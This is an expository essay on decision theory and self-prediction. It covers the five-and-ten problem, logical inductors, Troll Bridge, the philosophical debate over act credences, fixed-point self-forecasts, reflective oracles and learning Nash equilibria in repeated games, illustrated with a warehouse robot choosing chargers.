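Real agents are rarely certain of anything, so one might expect the problem to disappear once the agent uses probabilities. An agent of this kind estimates the value of the ten by supposing that it takes the ten and asking what it would then expect to receive. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

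P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this fraction is 0/0, which has no value. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined but doesn't guarantee a sensible value. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would probably do many harmful things as well. The agent therefore expects going right to be terrible, and it goes left for that reason alone.

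The agent could use better-founded probabilities than these. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. Its probabilities are like prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent using a logical inductor can still keep taking the five.

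Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets heavily that the ten would pay badly if the agent took it. The bet is conditional, so it is cancelled if the agent takes the five. The trader's bets make the ten look bad, so the agent takes the five and the trader gets its stake back. The trader can repeat this every round without losing money. This shows only that some logical inductors fail. A commenter on the post says that a logical inductor which gives probability 1 to everything already proved would solve this problem. The example stands in for harder decisions, where the agent can't prove in time what its actions pay and has to generalise from past cases.

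The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. Epsilon-exploration ensures this by making the agent take each action with some small probability ε, whatever it currently believes. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the ten almost always. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may learn only what happens when it explores.

One obvious problem with exploration is that an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes try a disastrous action. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that exploring an action can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the five. The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so its expectation is the same whichever bill the agent takes in an exploring round, and the ten always pays more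 in those rounds. The agent therefore learns to take the ten, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of a security guard whose employer can judge character well. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but a guard who regularly chooses to steal won't get the job.

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when the agent learns a fact other than its own choice. The agent learns a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1. But an agent that has seen a 0 gains nothing by taking the five, and one that has seen a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on 0, so it takes the ten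 either way. Before learning the bit, it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent could choose a policy using its original probabilities, an approach called updateless decision theory. A logical inductor has no such original probabilities to return to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory.

### Troll Bridge

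Playing chicken and exploration both keep an agent from being sure of its own action. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents a problem, due to Sam Eisenstat, in which these safeguards cause the failure. An agent can cross a bridge for a gain of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

The agent in the probabilistic version follows the chicken rule, which means it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0 and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if the two values are equal. It gives probability 1 to anything provable. The troll counts crossing under the chicken rule as a bad reason. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

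1. Suppose P is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent was certain of P, so it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected value.
3. So it crossed because it had given crossing a probability of 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

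The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it stays. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point and crossing safely earned 10 points, the agent would still stay, because it never weighs the risk. Much the same argument works against an exploring agent if the troll also punishes exploration. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop crossing.

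One reader defended the agent's reasoning in a version of the problem that uses only proofs. To cross, that agent would have to prove that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge really would blow up if the agent crossed. Demski replied that an agent should almost never evaluate an action by assuming it would be insane to take it. A chess player who did this could reject a good move because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because the player always rejected it. This seems right about chess, where a move has the same effect whatever the reason for it. But the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, and Demski allowed that the problem may be too hard to demand a solution. The problem also affects only agents that reason logically about themselves. An agent that learns purely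 from rewards may never learn to cross if the troll punishes its exploration, but it will cross if it starts out optimistic enough.

### Knowing one's choice too early

In these examples, the agent would do better if it knew less about its choice while making it. Unconditional knowledge, such as "I will not take the ten", is harmful, but the agent still needs conditional knowledge, such as "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars". Nesov observes that playing chicken can remove the unconditional knowledge and leave the conditional. For instance, two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other" without first proving that it will cooperate itself.

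People seem to choose sensibly even when they know what they will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the ten and tries to picture taking the five. She may come up with something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but this is harmless because she still concludes that the five is worse. A formal agent can get stuck taking the five because it makes an equally absurd prediction about taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that there is no satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, even when it knows everything else about its situation. They don't expect future machines to fail at choosing between banknotes.

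Once the warehouse robot has compared the chargers, it can safely record that it will be at charger 2 at three o'clock and plan the rest of its afternoon around that. But if it reasons by proof and treats that entry as a fact while it is still comparing the chargers, it can prove anything about what would happen at charger 1.

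## Can an agent assign probabilities to an action while it is still deciding?

Philosophers disagree about this. The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can go wrong by being certain of its choice too early, but an agent could also be uncertain. For example, a robot that is still choosing between two chargers might give a probability of 0.7 to choosing charger 2. A probability that a deliberating agent gives to one of its own available actions is called an act credence. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that agents should do without act credences, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

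The view has a weak and a strong form, which Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), states roughly as follows:

- Weak thesis: an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among.
- Strong thesis: an agent gives no probability at all to any of the options it is choosing among.

Both concern only the choice the agent is making now. Levi lets agents forecast their later choices, and lets onlookers forecast anyone's.

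Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong thesis but considers this wording of the weak one false. An agent choosing among three chargers can be certain that it will choose one of them, and this is already a prediction about its choice with probability 1. Levi calls this objection a quibble. He also objects that a probability of 0 doesn't always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet it remains possible that it won't. Levi's own weak thesis therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's full beliefs don't exclude that option.

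### Betting on one's own choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis uses bets. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs by the gambles they would accept. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if it rains. If an agent would buy or sell that bet for 70 cents, the agent's probability of rain is 0.7.

Someone now offers the robot a bet on its own choice. The bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the robot goes to charger 1, so buying it and going there gains the robot 40 cents. If charger 1 is worth 30 cents less to the robot than charger 2, the bet makes charger 1 the better choice, and the robot should buy the bet and go there. If charger 1 is worth 50 cents less, the robot should refuse the bet, even though the odds are the same.

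Whether an agent accepts a bet on its own action also depends on the size of the bet. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, an agent will switch to action A only for a gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so the agent accepts it. A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a gain of 2, so the agent refuses it, although the price is two-thirds of the payout in both bets. If the bets were on rain, an agent that accepted one should accept the other. A bet on one's own action works as a bonus for doing it, so whether the agent accepts the bet doesn't show how likely it thought the action was.

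Levi's version starts from the option the agent already prefers. Suppose the robot prefers charger 2, and a bet pays a dollar if it goes there. If the bet costs 99 cents, the robot should buy it, go to charger 2 and gain a cent. The same holds for any price below a dollar, and at a dollar the robot loses nothing. So if the price it would pay measures its belief, the robot is certain that it will go to charger 2, however slight its preference. By the weak thesis, charger 1 is then no longer an option. An agent with act credences would therefore have only its best options to choose from, so the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi rejects act credences because they lead to this result.

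Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy the bet and go to charger 2 is not the same as being willing to buy the bet. An agent that doubts whether it will go has a good reason not to pay a dollar for the bet. He gives the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate if she might stay in her lane. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the combined option, which rules out such doubts.

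Levi seems right about an agent that makes both choices at once. But Rabinowicz has another reply that doesn't depend on these doubts. He grants that a deliberating agent has no proper betting rate for its options, and concludes that betting rates are not always a good measure of belief. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), because placing the bet interferes with what the bet is about. Even a bet on rain can distort the measurement, since the person offering it may know something about the weather. These problems are reasons to distrust betting rates as a measure of belief, but they don't show that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its options.

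Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the robot's choice. The robot commits to either buying or selling the bet on charger 2 at a stated price, and the other party then decides which. As long as the robot has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives it no extra reason to go to charger 2 or to stay away. Suppose the price is 70 cents and the robot's act credence is 0.8. It can expect to gain 10 cents if it has to buy and to lose 10 cents if it has to sell, so an agent that guards against the worse case will refuse. Such an agent will accept only a price equal to its act credence, here 80 cents. As Rabinowicz admits, agents rarely know so little about what someone will ask of them, so this is hardly a practical test.

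Hájek objects to a different part of Levi's argument. Even if an agent is certain that it will choose the best option, it may not yet have worked out which option that is. Until then, it can regard several options as possible and give each a probability. This reply works well for a robot that needs time to compare chargers. An ideal reasoner would see the best option at once, but Hájek points out that it would have no need to deliberate.

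### Are act credences any use?

Spohn also argues that to choose well, an agent needs to know how good each option is, but not how likely it is to choose that option. Levi agrees. He allows that an agent might coherently assign probabilities to its own actions, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because they don't help it evaluate its options.

Whether this is true depends partly on how the agent evaluates them. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about what will happen. It weights the value V of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action:

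value of A = sum of P(o | A) × V(o).

Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. In one common form, it considers the possible states s of the parts of the world that the action can't influence:

value of A = sum of P(s) × V(A in s).

Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed. If q is the probability that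 the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

Neither calculation explicitly uses an act credence. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, the standard form of evidential decision theory, the agent does have act credences, because the usual formula for P(o | A) divides by P(A). Rabinowicz replies that an agent could have the conditional probability without having P(A). This seems reasonable, because the robot can have no view about whether it will go to charger 1 and still know how likely the charger is to be working when it gets there.

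Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem still involves act credences. He states the predictor's accuracy the other way round, as how often agents do what it predicted. To work out what a choice indicates about the prediction, the agent needs a probability r that the predictor predicted it would take one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time in this sense, the agent's act credence for taking one box must be 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r). Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem and that the two theories do not conflict over it. But an agent does not need a value for r if it knows how often the predictor is right given each choice, as in the calculation above.

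The strong thesis causes more trouble for causal decision theory. If x is the agent's act credence for taking one box, then q = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so an agent with a value for q also has one for x. In Newcomb's problem, q doesn't affect the choice. This fits the claim in *Levi on causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2002) that nothing in the theory forces agents to predict their own actions. But in other problems, q does affect the choice.

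Rabinowicz uses the Death in Damascus problem to show how act credences can affect deliberation. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where it expects to find him. Suppose Death is right 90 percent of the time and the man assigns a probability of 0.7 to fleeing. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so under causal decision theory he should stay. But as he becomes more likely to stay, Death becomes more likely to be in Damascus, and fleeing starts to look better. He needs an act credence to do this calculation. Evidential decision theory doesn't require one here, because he has a 10 percent chance of survival whichever city he chooses.

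Hájek finds other uses for act credences. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius have developed theories in which deliberation largely consists of revising them. Game theorists also use them. Robert Aumann's theory of correlated equilibrium, for instance, starts from probabilities for every combination of the players' actions, so each player has probabilities for its own actions. Rabinowicz adds that an agent could save effort by spending less time on unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose. Spohn objected that this mistakes decision theory for a theory of how agents deliberate. That may be so, but a robot with two seconds to choose a charger still has to decide how to use that time.

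Banning act credences also causes problems. Suppose that at two o'clock the robot uses its log of past choices to assign a probability of 0.9 to choosing charger 2 at three. When it starts to deliberate at three, the strong thesis requires it to drop that probability, although the log hasn't changed. The ban also rules out probabilities for some other events. In Hájek's example, a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to choosing Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek also imagines an agent that has forecasts for two people without knowing which of them it is. A robot could be in this position if it were watching two identical robots, one of them itself, through an overhead camera. When it discovered which robot it was, it would have to drop its forecast for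 that one.

Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose a detective is 75 percent confident that the butler did it, then finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to report that she is still 75 percent confident, but she has no new figure yet. The example makes it less strange for a probability to lapse for a while, but the robot, unlike the detective, may have no new evidence to think about.

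### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce argues that act credences are essential to seeing oneself as an agent. The robot can regard going to charger 2 as up to it only if it believes that deciding to go there would make it go there. In symbols, P(A | dA) = 1, where dA is the decision to do A. If the robot also assigns a probability to making that decision, it has an act credence for A. Joyce therefore has to explain how an agent can have beliefs about a decision it hasn't finished making.

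Joyce's explanation draws on earlier work by Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman. Anscombe contrasted a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If the basket doesn't match the record, the detective has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the list, the shopper has. Intentions are like the list, because the agent is supposed to make the world match them. Velleman argued that some of an agent's beliefs about itself also make themselves true, and that the agent is free to adopt any such belief because the evidence will support it once adopted. Joyce holds that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are of this kind.

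On this account, the robot might begin equally confident that it will decide on either charger. When it works out that charger 2 is closer, its confidence in "I decide on charger 2" rises. The rise is justified because the stronger this belief is, the better evidence it is that the decision will follow. Once the robot is certain, it has decided. Its confidence has to follow from how good the options look, and Joyce considers it a fallacy to reason from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this". A robot that reasoned this way could make a bad choice just because it expected to.

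Joyce later added that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) doubt that self-fulfilling belief is enough to explain this. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but before the toss nobody may ignore evidence that the coin is biased.

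They prefer an explanation based on the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not her own mind. If the owner of a guest house asks whether she will have toast, she thinks about the toast. If he then asks whether she expects to order toast today, he is in effect asking the same question. To answer from her record of past breakfasts instead, she would have to stop deciding for the moment.

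### What counts as a credence?

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. For Ramsey, a credence is a disposition to choose among gambles, and a deliberating agent can't have a credence of that kind about its present choice. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as partly a belief, so he can say that the agent does have a credence about what it will do. Both sides accept that the agent favours an action to some degree, and that this leaning doesn't rest on evidence in the usual way.

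The word "agent" is ambiguous too. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone forecasts his choices from his restaurant bookings and past purchases. Whether he has act credences then depends on whether the phone is part of him. A robot could easily contain such a forecasting program. Its designer must decide whether the routine that compares the chargers may read the program's output, but not what to call that output. In a case like Death in Damascus, her decision can change where the robot goes.

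Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek has refuted an implausible version of the thesis, and proposes that deliberation only complicates prediction. In her main example, which comes from Berislav Marušić, a woman who has kept 30 percent of her exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. It seems irrational for her to believe that she will succeed, but insincere to resolve to do something she expects not to do. A second runner always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women, but the first would be wrong to treat her 30 percent like the chance of winning a lottery, because it is up to her whether she keeps training.

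Vavova thinks the woman shouldn't ignore the figure either. Smokers who overlook how hard it is to quit tend to try in ways that are bound to fail. The figure can help her plan, for example by showing that she needs support. This version avoids gaps in her probabilities, but Vavova leaves open what probability she should assign to success. One suggestion is that it could be higher than 30 percent, which conflicts with the standard principle that credences should match known chances. The example also involves months of later choices, which Levi allows agents to predict, so it does little to defend his thesis about the present choice.

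### Finding the actions among the beliefs

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, takes a middle position. He agrees with Levi that once an agent has taken everything into account, it is certain what it will do and has nothing left to decide. Until then it has act credences, which show what the agent controls, a use that Spohn overlooked. Roughly, an agent sees something as under its control if learning that the thing is more desirable makes the agent expect it more. If the robot learns that charger 2 is faster, it becomes more confident that it will go there, but learning that an early delivery would be useful doesn't make it expect the truck any sooner. Herrmann accepts that such an agent is never certain what it will do while it could still do otherwise.

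A 2026 proposal identifies the actions of an artificial predictor, such as a language model, in a similar way. It treats the system as making only predictions, with no separate measure of value. The system's actions are the beliefs that become more likely to be true when it holds them. If believing "I go to charger 2" reliably sends a robot there, that belief is an action. The belief that the sun will rise is not an action, because holding it doesn't affect whether the sun rises.

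Consequences of actions also pass this test. "My battery will be full by four" becomes likelier when the robot believes it, because the robot then goes to charge, but having a full battery isn't something the robot does. The proposal tries to separate actions from consequences by tracing how beliefs take effect. The predictor's beliefs influence its motors or other outputs, and affect the rest of the world only through these. The proposal then counts only a smallest suitable set of the predictor's statements about itself as actions, and classes the full battery as a goal. It is still a sketch, without a full mathematical model.

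Even a perfect separation of actions from consequences would miss some cases. A nervous speaker who expects to blush is more likely to blush, but blushing is neither an action nor a consequence of one. Herrmann's condition gives a better result here, because learning that a blush would be embarrassing doesn't make the speaker expect it any less.

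## How can a self-prediction stay correct when it influences the action?

A forecast that influences an action can stay correct if it already allows for its own influence. Suppose an agent forecasts an action with probability p, and let f(p) be the probability that the agent takes the action once it has that forecast. The forecast is correct if

f(p) = p.

A forecast that solves this equation is a fixed point of f. It is a consistent self-prediction, meaning that it remains correct after the agent takes it into account.

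For example, suppose the robot's forecast for charger 2 also goes to the dispatching software, which gives more last-minute jobs to robots that are likely to be at a charger. A last-minute job makes the robot miss its slot. If the robot forecasts that it will reach the charger with probability p, let the actual probability be f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. With a forecast of 0, the robot would get no extra jobs and would reach the charger with probability 0.9. But if it forecasts 0.9, the extra jobs lower the probability to 0.45, and if it then forecasts 0.45, the probability rises to 0.675. The only correct forecast is 0.6, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The robot could find it by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, because each replacement halves the error.

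### Where the curve meets the diagonal

On a graph of f(p) against the forecast p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal line f(p) = p. Since both p and f(p) lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If f is continuous, the curve has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal at least once.

If an agent's response to a forecast changes abruptly, its curve can jump over the diagonal, leaving no correct forecast. Suppose a contrarian robot turns left if the forecast probability of "left" is below one half, and otherwise turns right. Its curve runs along the top of the square as far as the middle, then drops to the bottom without touching the diagonal. The man in Damascus has almost the same curve under causal decision theory, because he should avoid whichever city he is more likely to choose. But at exactly one half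 he is indifferent, so he may flee with any probability. This adds a vertical line that joins the two pieces of the curve and crosses the diagonal at one half, so a forecast of one half can be correct.

Randomness also explains why the curve in the dispatching example is smooth and slopes gently, since the last-minute jobs depend partly on chance. If a robot's action depended only on the forecast, f(p) would always be 0 or 1, so the curve would be either flat or discontinuous.

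A curve can also meet the diagonal several times. Suppose other robots tend to leave charger 2 free when the forecast for it is high and to occupy it when the forecast is low, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0, one half and 1. A robot that starts from a forecast of 0.6 and keeps correcting it ends up near 1, and one that starts from 0.4 ends up near 0. Both final forecasts are correct, but if charger 2 is the faster one, the second robot charges more slowly because of its own forecasts. Comparing its final forecast with what it does would not reveal the problem, because the forecast comes true every time.

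### An oracle for questions about itself

With several agents, each forecast may depend on all the others. Meulemans and colleagues call this the problem of consistent mutual prediction. Two robots can't solve it by running each other's code, because each simulation would contain the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) cites Ken Binmore's observation that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't help, because it covers ordinary programs but not programs that use the same oracle.

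They propose a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define it as follows. A query (T, x, p) consists of a program T, which can flip coins and consult the oracle, an input x, and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The answer must obey two rules:

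- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In any other case the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any probability. If T always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the only such case is when the probability of 1 is exactly the threshold p. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle has this choice over a range of thresholds. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must then answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7, but may give either answer from 0.5 to 0.7.

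The contrarian program C queries the oracle on whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. C then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, C outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. If a is less than one half, C outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The first rule then requires the answer yes, so a = 1, which is a contradiction.
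2. If a is greater than one half, C outputs 0 with probability greater than one half. The second rule then requires the answer no, so a = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So a is exactly one half. C then outputs 1 with probability one half, which is the threshold, and the rules allow a random answer.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer C's query as if by tossing a fair coin. The probability is one half because the threshold in the query is one half. If the threshold were 0.9, the same reasoning would give a = 0.1, and C would output 1 with probability 0.9.

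An engineer can put the same query to the oracle, but the answer won't tell her which way the robot will turn, because the oracle makes a new random choice each time. She can learn only that the two turns are equally likely. The robot can also estimate its own probabilities as closely as it likes by asking about one threshold after another. But it can't reliably tell whether a probability exactly equals a threshold, so it can't change its behavior abruptly at the exact point where doing so would make every forecast wrong.

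### Why such an oracle exists

An answer that works for C might conflict with the answer for some other program, and there are infinitely many programs. Fallenstein and colleagues use a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to show that all the answers can be consistent with one another. The theorem extends the argument about the diagonal to cases where f gives a set of permitted values instead of one, like the vertical line in the middle of the man's graph.

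Imagine an infinite list that contains, for every query, a probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every program, a probability that it outputs 1. Most such lists contradict themselves. The proof assigns to each list a set of revised lists, using these rules:

- If a program's listed probability is above a query's threshold, the revised probability of yes is 1. If it is below, the revised probability is 0. If the two are equal, any value is permitted.
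- The revised probability for a program comes from its next step. If the next step is a coin flip, for example, it is the average of the listed probabilities for the two ways the program could continue. If the next step is a call to the oracle, the average uses the listed probability of yes.

A list that belongs to its own set of revisions needs no correction, and it describes a reflective oracle. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a list exists if the sets of revisions meet certain conditions. The main condition is that each set is convex, meaning that if two values are permitted, so is every value between them. Meeting it requires random answers. Without randomness, the only permitted values in a tie would be 0 and 1, and the curve could jump over the diagonal again.

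The proof doesn't show how to find the list, and no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If a program could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes to within one third, a contrarian could defeat that program just as it could defeat the forecasting routine F. This contrarian would use no randomness, so the rules would require the oracle to give a definite yes or no about it, and an estimate with an error of less than a third would be enough to tell which.

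Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can make successive guesses at each answer that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is. Their program arranges all queries in a sequence. At stage k it has approximate answers to the first k queries, and it checks them by running the queried programs for k steps. If it can't extend its answers without breaking a rule, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the program revises any given answer only finitely often, though it can't determine which revision is the last.

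### Matching pennies

With a reflective oracle, an agent can choose well among opponents that are trying to predict it. Suppose the robot can go to charger 1, worth u₁, or charger 2, worth u₂, with both values between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues' method uses a program E that works out what each choice would lead to and outputs 1 with probability

(u₂ − u₁ + 1) / 2.

E's probability exceeds one half exactly when charger 2 is better, so the robot asks the oracle whether it does and goes to charger 2 if the answer is yes. The world that E simulates can include other agents of the same kind without causing an infinite regress, because each agent makes only one call to the oracle. However, E must already contain a model of what would happen under each choice, so the method assumes an answer to the five-and-ten problem and doesn't supply one.

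In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were ordinary deterministic programs that could predict each other, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would avoid the first's, which is impossible. With the oracle, let s be the probability that the second player chooses heads. If s is greater than one half, the first player does best by always choosing heads. The second player then does best by always choosing tails, so s = 0, which contradicts the assumption. A value of s below one half leads to a similar contradiction, so s must be one half, and the same reasoning applies to the first player. All the randomness comes from the oracle, which has to break an exact tie.

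Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

### Learning to predict one another

So far, the players have known each other's programs. Robots from different manufacturers would have to learn from experience how the others behave. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who meet repeatedly, start with probabilities for each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and choose the best reply. They found that the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is using.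 This probability can be tiny at first because it grows as rival hypotheses make worse predictions.

This condition is hard to meet, because a player's best reply depends on its beliefs and may be a strategy that no player's beliefs include. Nachbar (2003) gives a simple example in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Two players of matching pennies each assume that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and try to learn that bias. But a player who estimates that the other chooses heads 53 percent of the time does best to pick one side outright rather than toss a coin. Each player is therefore sure that the other is tossing a coin when neither is, as though, Nachbar says, each were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

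The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best reply for any player who considers every strategy in the class possible. Leike and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, then always defects. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply can fall outside it.

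Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with coin flips and a reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes a program that mixes the strategies in the class, giving each some weight, which can represent a player's initial beliefs. Ordinarily such a mixture would be harder to compute than the strategies in it, partly because some programs never finish and leave part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns this probability in the same way for every player. The class also contains a best reply to these beliefs, because a player can use the oracle to compare the values of its actions, as the robot did with its chargers.

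*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gives a full proof. In its version of repeated matching pennies, both players know the rules and begin with beliefs that cover the whole class. If they care mainly about the current round, they come close to choosing heads half the time. This is surprising because a player who follows Bayes' rule never needs to randomise.

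Players who have to learn the game as well as each other's strategies can get stuck repeating the same strategy. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. The second could do better, but it never tries anything else because it began with a strong belief that if it did, it would never win again. The first has a similar belief about its own pattern. A grain of truth lets each player predict what will happen if it carries on, but not what would happen if it did something else.

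Leike and colleagues show that a method called Thompson sampling avoids this problem. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player explore enough that its strategy is close to a best reply with probability approaching 1. The guarantee covers only the situations that arise, so the players may still be wrong about what would happen in others.

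### Escaping the impossibility theorems

Two earlier results seemed to rule out any such solution. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy the other was certain would not occur. His 2003 paper argues this more clearly using what he calls a strategy's evil twin, an opposing strategy that anyone who learned to predict it would see made the original a mistake. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy is the one that beats it every round. If each player's beliefs include an evil twin for every strategy the other considers possible, and the players can learn to predict all these strategies, then none of the strategies can be a best reply.

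Nachbar extends the argument to strategies that randomise by assuming that each has a deterministic counterpart in the same class, which takes an action only where the original gives it at least some minimum probability. Ordinary programs with coin flips satisfy this assumption, because one can calculate roughly how likely each action is and always take a likely one. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class with the oracle does not. They describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program in a fixed list would do and then does the opposite. If that program is deterministic, the strategy always differs from it in round t. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere in the list, so none can be the required counterpart. Doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts therefore makes mutual prediction possible here, because it breaks an assumption of the theorem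 that would rule it out.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also replies to Nachbar, but without an oracle. Players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Beliefs that allow this exist for an important class of games that includes coordination games.

The other result concerns exact ties. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine a game of matching pennies in which, depending on the outcome, one player buys the other an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat. If player B thinks that A will choose heads with probability 0.127, she will randomise only if that makes the expected values of heads and tails exactly equal for her. Only finitely many forecasts are possible at any point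 in the game, and her tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore choose heads or tails for certain, and they can't both predict this correctly, because the loser would switch. Foster and Young prove that the problem remains for players who think ahead, whatever method they use to learn from each other's actions.

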